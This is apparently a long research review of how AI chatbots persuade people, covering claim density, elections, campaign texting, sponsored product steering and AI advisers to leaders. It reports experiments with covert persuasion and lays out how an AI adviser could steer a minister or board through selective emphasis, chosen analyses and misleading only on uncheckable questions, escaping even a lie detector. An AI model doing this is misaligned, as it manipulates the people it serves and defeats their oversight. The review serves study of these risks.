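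Most of the evidence suggests that falsehoods do not persuade better than facts. In one condition, the researchers told a Llama model to make information up. Its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict a larger persuasive effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making many claims, since a model that has to keep producing facts may run short of solid ones and start to use doubtful ones.

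In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues asked listeners whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Slowing the AI down

If arguments persuade through the information they contain, the AI's speed should matter a great deal. In the 2026 experiments, its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, compared with 54 words and about 95 seconds for elite debaters.

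Hackenburg and colleagues removed this advantage in one condition. They delayed the AI's replies by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average length of 51 words. The delay was easy to impose, but the models obeyed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day with this formula:

next target = (desired average − share collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

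If the messages had averaged 60 words when half of the conversations were complete, the next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words. In the end, the messages averaged 55 words.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in each conversation, fell from about 37 to about 12. Listeners' ratings suggest that the main loss was information. Their ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about 6 or 7. The slower AI also seemed more human.

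This is the best evidence that the AI's lead over experts depends on speed and volume. But the restriction changed message length, the wait between messages and the number of claims all at once, so it can't show which mattered. Waiting a minute and a half for a short reply might put people off, or give them time to think of objections.

### What the number of claims explains

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared 13 conditions from their first two experiments, some with human persuaders and some with AI. In a linear fit, the logarithm of the average number of claims in each condition accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. When they counted only accurate claims, the figure fell to 75%.

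On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the number of claims goes with the same gain in persuasiveness, so the hundredth claim would add far less than the tenth. The unrestricted AI made 37 claims to the restricted AI's 12, which is about 1.6 doublings, and it was 4.2 points more persuasive, so each doubling corresponds to roughly 2.6 points.

The 2025 experiments had similar results. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among commercial models. Claim density also seems to be rising. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer model given the same persuasion prompt made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 study, though the comparison wasn't controlled.

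Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why messages with more claims tend to be more persuasive, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little to the case. More claims might also make it more likely that one of them will convince a particular listener. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one.

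If an AI's claims persuade people because each one adds something, a listener who changes their mind is responding to evidence, at least when the claims are true. If people are only impressed by the number of claims, the AI is exploiting a weakness in their judgement, which is much closer to manipulation. An experiment could distinguish these two explanations by padding conversations with true but irrelevant claims, which should work only if listeners are going by quantity.

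### Whether more claims cause more persuasion

An R² of 0.89 from only 13 averages is not proof. Nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, which varied because the conditions used different persuaders. Those persuaders also differed in many other ways, including how much they knew and how fast they wrote. A well-informed persuader will make more claims and may also choose better ones. With only 13 points, the gap between 0.89 and 0.75 is also weak evidence that accuracy is unimportant.

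Some of the papers' figures also don't fit a simple theory that the number of claims determines how persuasive an argument is. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they went from about 3 to about 4.6. The restricted AI made about 12 but was only as persuasive as they were, so the debaters persuaded more per claim. The researchers' statistical model provides weak evidence of the same pattern. When the restricted AI is included, the model's estimate for humans is 1.4 points higher than for AI at a given number of claims, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0.

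The reward model raises a similar problem. It led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would add about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32 points. Most of the gain presumably came from better claims or better wording. The value of a claim may differ between models, but it would have to be nearly seven times as high for the extra claims to explain the full gain.

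Experiments that remove facts provide stronger evidence that facts cause the persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI argue against it. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 0–100 scale. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

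The AI was about as effective when told to inform people rather than persuade them, and when participants thought of the conversation as a debate. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. So facts and reasoning, but not friendliness, seem necessary for a large effect, at least against conspiracy theories.

Costello and colleagues also asked the AI to be brief. This halved the length of its messages and cut the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7, but belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than before. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that the number of claims is what counts. If each doubling of the number of claims adds 2.6 points to the effect, losing a third of them should reduce it by only about 1.5 points. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, and a loss of 1.5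 is right at the edge of its 95% interval.

The AI's task may also differ between the two lines of research. People who believed a conspiracy theory had told the AI why they believed it, and a few facts that answer those reasons might be enough to persuade them. Someone with a vague opinion about the state pension age has no such reasons to answer, so a persuader may have to try many arguments to find one that works. This would support the second of the three explanations, but no experiment has tested it directly.

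### Confident wording

A rival explanation is that AI persuades people by sounding confident. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while a partner tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Participants followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders, who were paid for success, 59.9% of the time.

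The researchers then looked for features of the text that might explain the gap. Claude used more "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", and participants were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. Multiplying the two relationships gives an estimate that confident wording accounted for about 1.5 percentage points of Claude's 7.6-point lead, or a fifth.

Liu and colleagues were cautious about this result because they only counted words, and confident wording might go along with something they did not measure. Their paper also contains some evidence against it. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, used maximizers even more often than Claude but was not significantly more persuasive than the humans overall. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14. The estimated effect of length was 6.5 percentage points, larger than that of confident wording,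 but too uncertain to rule out zero.

The 2026 experiments are a more direct test. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI used fewer maximizers (words like "totally") than the human persuaders, and that adjusting for confident and cautious wording did not reduce its lead. Confident wording may help in a quick quiz, where people have little else to go on, but it can't explain why AI beat the debaters. A word count might still miss other things that make text sound certain, such as an exact percentage.

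### Longer use of the same chatbot

These were all short conversations with strangers. An AI that someone uses every day might gain much more from that person's trust and from detailed knowledge of them than the 0.43 points gained from a few personal facts.

Trust seems to grow with use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Each day they felt closer to it and rated it as more competent and useful. But this happened just as much with a version that remembered nothing as with versions that used earlier conversations or a long questionnaire. People were at first less willing to take advice from the personalised versions, possibly because it was unsettling that an AI they had just started using knew so much about them. The study measured receptiveness to advice and did not test whether the AI could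 change anyone's opinions.

Some effects appear only with repetition. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers varied how strongly an AI tried to form a relationship with its users. This affected whether people said goodbye to it, a sign of attachment, in the study with repeated conversations but not in the single-conversation study. A short experiment could therefore miss influence that takes weeks to develop.

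Repetition can also make an AI less persuasive. Claude's lead in the quiz began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about 1 point per question, mostly when it was arguing for wrong answers. Once participants were confident that it had argued for a wrong answer, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. They didn't become similarly wary of human persuaders. However, half of the advice in the quiz was meant to mislead, and an assistant that was right nearly all the time would give its users far fewer reasons to doubt it.

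*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) came closest to testing a familiar chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a working assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

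The secret arguments had little opportunity to change opinions, because four in ten users never had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income, and the rest had only a few. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured social media. These conversations moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and some of the effect remained three weeks later. In the basic income experiment, the openly persuasive conversation took place with a separate chatbot inside a survey, so the experiment does not show whether the same arguments would have worked better coming from an assistant that people had used for three months.

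## What the measured effects mean for elections and sales

The experiments that found large effects paid people to sit through a persuasive conversation. A campaign can't do that for a whole electorate, and the basic income experiment suggests how much this matters. Velez and colleagues treated a survey question as a mock ballot on a basic income of $1,500 a month. One open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden arguments would have changed it by about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

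Shoppers who ask an assistant to recommend a product have already started the conversation, so AI may influence what people buy more easily than how they vote.

### Experiments during real elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI argue for candidates in three national elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 people rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They then chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, wrote about it, and exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported one of the candidates. The researchers later ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

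These experiments had no neutral control group. Lin and colleagues instead compared people who had talked to AIs on opposite sides:

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference, in points | Gap in intended votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

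If the two AIs in each country were equally persuasive, each moved people by about half of the gap, or roughly 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in Canada and Poland. These estimates, rather than the full gaps, are comparable to effects from studies with a neutral control group. The American effect was probably smaller because most voters already knew a lot about Harris and Trump, though the experiments differed in other ways too.

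Facts mattered here, as in the policy experiments. When the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. Removing personalisation in Poland made no clear difference.

Opinions moved much further on a question that people had thought about less. Massachusetts was voting on whether to legalise some psychedelic drugs, and strong opponents who talked to an AI arguing for legalisation ended up 14.8 points more supportive than opponents in a control group. The comparison included only 99 people, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

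In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the paper, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. They also note that AIs arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, in every country and with every model.

The AI probably persuaded participants more easily because the researchers had told them it was neutral and non-judgemental, and corrected this only afterwards. A candidate's own chatbot would probably lack this advantage, because voters would know which side it was on.

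### AI compared with campaign advertising

Campaigns already pay for ways to persuade people, so they need to know whether AI works better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested this at Yale University in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They randomly assigned Americans to chat with an AI, watch a 30–60 second video of a person, or watch an unrelated video. The AI and the person both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

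The AI raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. On a second issue, the AI argued against a higher minimum wage and raised opposition by 13.6 points. The estimate for a video was 5.9 points, but this comparison is weaker because a technical fault had replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead used a result from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

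The prompt asking for facts, which had worked best in the large British study, was no more persuasive overall here than a plain instruction to persuade. It made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive (12.7 points, against 17.1), so the best instructions may depend on the model.

The video result may be more useful for judging what AI could do in an election. The video moved opinion by 13.5 points in a survey, but Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Part of the difference is that changing a vote is harder than changing an opinion about tuition fees. Much of the rest is probably that real viewers ignore advertisements, forget them or see the other side's as well. If the effect of AI conversations shrank in the same proportion, it would still be about one and a half times that of advertisements, but it would be small.

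A conversation also requires more of the voter than an advertisement does. A person can take in an advertisement while waiting for a programme to resume, but the typical conversation in the Yale experiment took seven turns, and the participant had to type a reply each time.

### Why attitude points are not votes

A voter who moves from 20 to 33 on a 100-point scale has changed their mind considerably and will probably still vote the same way. A voter who moves from 48 to 52 may switch sides. The number of votes that a campaign gains therefore depends on how many people are close to the point at which they would switch. If everyone moves by the same small amount:

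votes gained, in percentage points ≈ shift in points × percentage of voters at each point of the scale near the switching point

Suppose an AI moves every voter 4 points toward a candidate on a preference scale. If 1.5% of voters are at each point near the middle, the candidate gains about 6 percentage points of the vote. In a polarised electorate, with only 0.3% at each of those points, the candidate gains 1.2 percentage points.

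The open conversation about basic income shifted attitudes by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 12 points out of 100, but changed support on the mock ballot by 21 percentage points. Many people presumably had weak views on basic income, so a small shift was enough to change their vote. In the three elections, by contrast, the gaps in intended votes were mostly about the same size as the gaps in preference, or smaller. Someone who knows only the shift in attitudes could therefore overestimate or underestimate the change in votes.

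AI can move people from opposition to support on single issues. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and other human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of listeners who had initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. The figure for the human groups was between 24% and 34%.

But someone can change their mind about the state pension age and still vote for the same party, because they care more about something else. They may also stay at home on election day. And all of these figures come from asking people, minutes after the conversation, about a vote they might not cast for weeks.

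### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Campaigns also win by getting people who already agree with them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and others had AI ask 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

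Conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, they raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People also gave about 8 pence more to the organisation.

The AIs that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. This is weak evidence, because with so few combinations the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. The results for particular strategies are more informative. Giving facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 percentage points. The effect was 21.2 points for helping people make a definite plan and 23.7 points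 for a prompt that let the AI combine all of the methods.

The researchers' explanation is that opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons needs a reason to sign now rather than more facts about the weapons.

Lin and colleagues found much the same in the American election. An AI arguing for one candidate changed preferences mostly among the other candidate's supporters, and made its own candidate's supporters more likely to say they would vote. Among supporters who weren't already certain to vote, those who talked to their candidate's AI rated their likelihood of voting 4 to 5 points higher than those who talked to the opposing AI. In Canada, the researchers found no clear overall effect on people's stated likelihood of voting.

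Studies that measure only opinions therefore miss effects on behavior, which campaigns value. But signing a petition takes a minute, and in the experiment the website was one click away, while voting may mean queueing after work several weeks after the conversation.

### How reach limits the effect

The effect on a whole electorate depends on how many voters have a conversation at all:

average shift = share of voters reached × effect on each person reached

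Suppose a campaign holds conversations with 5% of voters, and each conversation is as persuasive as those in the experiments with expert humans. The immediate effect in those experiments was 12.9 points, so the average attitude across all voters moves by 0.05 × 12.9, or about 0.65 points. If the election comes many months later, when only 1.9 points of the effect remain, the average shift is 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.1 points.

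By the same equation, a campaign would have to talk to about 8% of voters just before the election to move the average by one point, or to 53% if it started many months earlier. A campaign with a limited budget should therefore hold its conversations as late as it can, although its opponents will also be competing for attention then.

Even 5% may be optimistic. In the 2026 race for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a Democratic-aligned group hired the company Convos to text voters, inviting them to talk to a chatbot about the candidate. According to Deseret News (2026), the company messaged more than a million people and had just over 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or about one for every 100 people messaged. Even if each conversation produced the full 12.9-point shift, the average shift among everyone texted would be only 0.13 points.

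The people who reply are not a random sample of voters. Many probably support the candidate already, so the conversation is less likely to change their opinion and more likely to get them to vote. The opposing campaign can also buy a chatbot. If both chatbots reach the same number of voters and argue equally well, their effects should roughly cancel out.

### The case for scepticism

Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results in the near future. The idea of mass persuasion through digital technology is old. He expects AI to do more damage by slowly eroding trust in institutions.

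Evidence on how often people discuss politics with chatbots supports him about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic count from the last week of September 2026, during the midterm campaign, which found that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its Claude model. Only about 0.01% of conversations included a request for advice on how to vote. On the researchers' own platform, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterms. They also think people who bring up politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most politically engaged, and those people's opinions are usually the hardest to change.

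A chatbot could bring up politics itself, but this seems to lower users' opinion of it slightly. People whose assistant secretly argued about basic income were slightly more likely to say it was biased, and said they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, even though it had instructions to raise the subject at most once per conversation.

Limited exposure explains only part of the weak effect. After adjusting for the people who never encountered the argument, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. People whose usual topics gave the assistant more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The hidden arguments were made in passing and typically ran to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.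 A persuader who wants to stay hidden has to accept less exposure and lower-quality arguments, both of which weaken the effect.

### What could make the effects larger

People who disagree can point out that AI conversations are cheap, that a campaign can repeat them, and that voters already consult chatbots without a campaign asking them to.

Low cost is an advantage, since a campaign that pays canvassers by the hour must choose which doors to knock on. But voters still have to be willing to talk. In Wisconsin, about 99% of the people who got a text did not accept the offer, and sending each of them five more texts might mainly have annoyed them.

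Nobody has shown that the effects of repeated conversations add up. If they did, and each conversation had a lasting effect of 2 points, five conversations would move a person by 10. Velez and colleagues surveyed their participants every week and saw no clear growth in the effect, though a series of full conversations might have more effect than occasional mentions.

The most serious possibility is that voters are swayed by a chatbot they already use, because they start those conversations themselves. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by Free Systems, found that Americans mostly ask for information rather than recommendations, and ask more often near elections. It also quotes a July 2026 New York Times report about voters who photographed their ballots and asked a chatbot to help fill them in. A voter facing twelve unfamiliar names on a ballot has weak opinions,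 wants help and is about to vote, which is when a small push could matter most.

Such a voter normally uses an assistant that hasn't been instructed to favour anyone, so the danger depends on whether somebody can change what it says. Campaign chatbots would most likely shift the vote by well under one percentage point. That would still be enough to decide a very close race, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge about their own small result.

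### AI in the campaigns of 2026

Campaigns used AI to talk to voters in 2026. Ahead of the November midterms, NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) described bots that learn to sound like a candidate, hold personal conversations by text and record what each voter wants. In late October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described campaigns as still experimenting with the technology, mainly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

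The strongest claims about these tools come from people who sell them. Aaron Sheeks, whose company Akillion provides bots to campaigns, told NPR that the aim was to "put the microphone back in the hand of the voter". Others in the political texting business expect AI to transform campaigns, but some told NPR that political texts are limited and annoying, and that AI won't improve them. The Wisconsin figures probably come from Convos itself, and they count conversations. A person can reply to a text without reading the answer or changing their mind.

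Campaigns also use AI for work other than persuading voters directly. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) cites an American Association of Political Consultants survey, which found that 64% of Republican consultants and 49% of Democratic ones used AI daily at work. Daily use could mean little more than drafting emails. Some Republican campaigns, however, use Aaru, a system that simulates groups of voters with AI agents and polls the agents. A campaign might use the results to choose its message.

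Campaigns also worry about chatbots they don't control. In WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), the maker of Campsight, a tool for tracking chatbots' answers, says voters used to ask canvassers about something they had seen on social media, and now ask whether what ChatGPT said about the candidate is true. According to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*, strategists in both parties are trying to influence those answers. It cites an estimate by Evertune, an AI marketing company, of 650,000 political prompts a week. Evertune did the research for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, and companies of this kind benefit if campaigns believe chatbots matter.

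The best independent evidence from the campaign season is the basic income experiment, which ran from August to September among registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. It tested persuasion about a policy rather than a candidate. A campaign could test its own chatbot by randomly choosing which voters get its texts. American voter files record who voted, so the campaign could measure any effect on turnout directly. The files don't record how people voted, so it would need surveys to find out whether anyone had changed sides.

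### Steering shoppers towards a product

AI had a much larger effect on shopping in an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In it, 2,012 American e-book readers picked a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

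Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher. The rest talked to one of five leading AI models under various instructions. Afterwards, everyone said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. People who noticed no bias scored zero for detection.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
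|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format made little difference by itself, since an AI that only showed sponsored books first did about as well as the search page. Nearly all the effect came from the instruction to persuade. Labels and an explicit warning reduced the effect by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

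The AI often steered people toward a sponsored book by making the others less appealing. People were more likely to choose the sponsored book when the AI had added caveats to its descriptions of the alternatives, or had described them briefly and flatly. Enthusiastic language about the sponsored book wasn't linked to people choosing it, but the AI used such language almost every time, so its effect is hard to judge. The models rarely invented facts and mostly relied on selective emphasis, which a shopper can't easily detect without knowing the other books.

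After choosing, participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, because people who had been talked into a book valued it as much as those who had chosen more freely. But the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and most people still preferred a dollar, so they may not have cared much which book they got, which would have made their choice easy to change.

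The AI did not make people more willing to give up a dollar for a book, but it largely determined which book they took. That may be enough for a seller, since a publisher would pay for that influence. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products.

The steering carried some risk for the seller. When the researchers revealed which books they had been promoting, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive AI, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Most people who had wanted the book still kept it.

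The effect could be larger in a real shop, where an advertiser could match products to each customer's tastes instead of promoting books at random. It would probably be smaller for an expensive purchase such as a laptop, because buyers can read reviews and compare prices before paying. The researchers asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere.

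## How an AI adviser could steer a government or a company

Changing the decision of a cabinet or a company board may only require persuading one or two people, whereas a campaign has to reach a large share of voters to change an election result. Ministers and directors are usually busy, well informed and familiar with lobbyists, so a short chat with a stranger would probably have little effect. An AI adviser they use every day has a better chance of influencing them, because it affects which problems reach them, what evidence they see and which options they consider.

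### A president and a chatbot

In December 2025, US President Donald Trump met Elon Musk, the owner of the chatbot Grok, in the Oval Office. Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy, according to an official who was there (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*).

House Judiciary Democrats (2026), in a letter to Trump about these conversations, cite press reports that he asked Grok how Venezuelans would respond if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. A few weeks later Trump ordered the capture. Exiled Venezuelans in the United States did celebrate, and Trump reportedly "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

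The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that the letter comes from political opponents and that there is no evidence the chatbot determined the operation. A human specialist might well have given the same answer. But the episode shows how an adviser can gain standing with a leader, who has a reason to ask again when an answer seems to come true.

In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, the political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026) worries that AI will hand leaders back their own assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis". The AI would then make a leader surer of an existing plan rather than steer them toward a new one. But people tend to like advisers who agree with them, so an agreeable AI could also build trust that it, or its owner, might later use for another purpose.

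### How an adviser gains influence

A new adviser first has to be useful. A record of good advice is a sensible reason to trust someone, but it offers little protection against an adviser that misleads only rarely. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that her AI misleads her on 1% of questions, and a 90% chance that it is always right. She checks 50 answers and finds no mistakes. A misleading AI would pass that check with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so her suspicion should fall only from 10% to about 6%:

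0.10 × 0.61 ÷ (0.10 × 0.61 + 0.90) ≈ 0.06

If the AI misleads her only on questions that she can't check, the 50 correct answers are no evidence against it at all.

Senior officials have always needed somebody to summarise papers and decide what deserves their attention. As a minister comes to trust an AI, she gives it more of this work, letting it sort her email, draft her briefings and summarise her meetings. She then sees much of the government through the AI's summaries and can't judge what it left out.

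An AI adviser could influence a leader without saying anything false. It could choose whether to mention a risk in the first line of a briefing or on the ninth page. If she asks for the arguments against a plan, it could give her the weakest ones, and she would feel that she had heard both sides.

A careful minister who checks an important claim with other people may still be relying on one AI, because her chief of staff and the think tank whose report is on her desk may have asked the same AI she did. Suppose that each source is right 80% of the time and that she starts with even odds. If three independent sources agree, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 to 1, or 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If all three got their answer from one AI, the odds are still only 4 to 1, or 80%, though she may feel 98% sure.

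Something similar has already happened by accident. According to a CNN report cited by House Judiciary Democrats, an intelligence report alleged that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military was preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. To its readers, the report had looked like a human analyst's judgement. But officials caught the mistake, so ordinary checking can still work.

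Asking an AI for its sources helps less than it seems to. Bryson (2026) points out in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* that there is no reason to believe a chatbot's answer came from the sources it cites. People can still check whether those sources support the answer, but this takes time. Bryson also thinks there is no simple way to monitor whether a president is using AI well. In her view, the more powerful a person is, the more they need a network of people around them who can hold them to account.

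Finally, refusing the AI's help can put people at a disadvantage. If one company's managers act on its recommendations within the hour while a rival's managers spend a week checking them, the rival may lose business even if its decisions are slightly better. The same could be true of two politicians or two armies. The pressure to go along with the AI is strongest when its advice is good, so giving in isn't necessarily foolish. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) warns that many people will "blindly defer" to assistants that seem smarter than they are, because people are known to defer to perceived experts. That is a prediction, and experiments on managers and officials give a better idea of how far professionals actually defer.

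### How to steer a judge without lying

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that one person can steer another without lying or hiding any results. In its example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible from a judge who believes that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely.

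The law requires the prosecutor to report the full result of any investigation. But the prosecutor chooses what to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, since 30% is below 50%. With a perfect test, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better with a worse test, one that always gives the result "guilty" for guilty people but also gives it for three in seven innocent people. For 100 defendants, the results are:

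| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Of the 60 people whose test result is "guilty", 30 are actually guilty. The judge therefore thinks each of the 60 is 50% likely to be guilty and convicts them all, even though she knows that 70 of the 100 people are innocent and that the prosecutor picked the test to get convictions.

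The prosecutor can't do better than 60%. A test can sort defendants into groups but can't change how many are guilty, so the judge's beliefs have to average 30% across all defendants. The prosecutor gets the most convictions by leaving a share *x* of defendants at exactly 50%, just enough to convict, and the rest at 0%:

x × 0.5 + (1 − x) × 0 = 0.3, so x = 0.6

More generally, the highest possible share of convictions is the judge's starting belief in guilt divided by the belief she requires to convict. If she required 90% certainty, the prosecutor could win convictions in at most 33% of cases (0.3 ÷ 0.9), barely more than the 30% a perfect test would produce. A decision-maker who demands strong evidence before acting is therefore much harder to steer.

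The judge also gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent people. With the prosecutor's test, she is still right about 70 people, 30 guilty and 40 innocent. A perfect test would make her right every time.

An AI adviser could be in the prosecutor's position. Suppose a company's board believes that 30% of possible takeovers would pay off, and approves any it considers at least 50% likely to succeed. If the AI chooses which analysis to run, it could pick one that all the good deals and three in seven of the bad ones would pass, and the board would approve 60% of deals. Everything the AI told the board would be true, and the AI would believe it, so even a perfect lie detector would not detect a lie.

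The board could ask the AI why it chose that analysis, and with a lie detector in use, the AI would have to admit its motive. But this wouldn't help in the model, because the judge already knows the prosecutor's motive and still convicts 60 people. Letting somebody else choose the analysis would help. A real board might also be easier to steer than the judge. If its members assumed the analysis was fair, the AI could pick one that even more bad deals would pass.

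### Where the model applies

The trick depends on a yes-or-no decision, where a small change in belief can flip the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a politician who can choose any point on a scale, such as the level of a tax, and a lobbyist who pays for a study. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a mixture:

ideal policy = α × (best policy for society) + (1 − α) × (the lobby's own target)

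The lobbyist does best with a study that reveals everything if α is more than one half, and with no study at all if α is less than one half. A misleadingly vague study never beats the better of these two options. So an AI adviser would have more to gain from choosing its tests when leaders decide whether to approve a merger or authorise an attack than when they set a budget.

Studies funded by industry often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, or that lobbyists may distort results after obtaining them. The lobbyist's aims may also differ from those in their simple example. All three explanations could also apply to an AI and its users.

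In *Bayesian Persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2022) asked whether this model could help people learn from a persuasive AI. Eric Neyman replied that it might be the wrong model, because developers can choose what to reward an AI for, whereas the judge can't choose what the prosecutor wants. Developers could penalise an AI heavily for withholding information. He thought that getting it to tell the truth would be much harder, and the model assumes that the prosecutor tells the truth. But a penalty for withholding works only if somebody can tell that information is missing, which is difficult when the AI has read far more than the people training it. Charlie Steiner replied that a real AI might get a judge to do something other than weigh the evidence correctly.

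There is a little evidence that language models behave as the theory predicts. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), models tried to persuade other models, and the larger ones revealed information in patterns closer to the theory's predictions. However, the listeners were not people, and the researchers estimated how much a model revealed only indirectly, from how similar its messages were in different contexts.

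### Politics and lobbying in AI 2027

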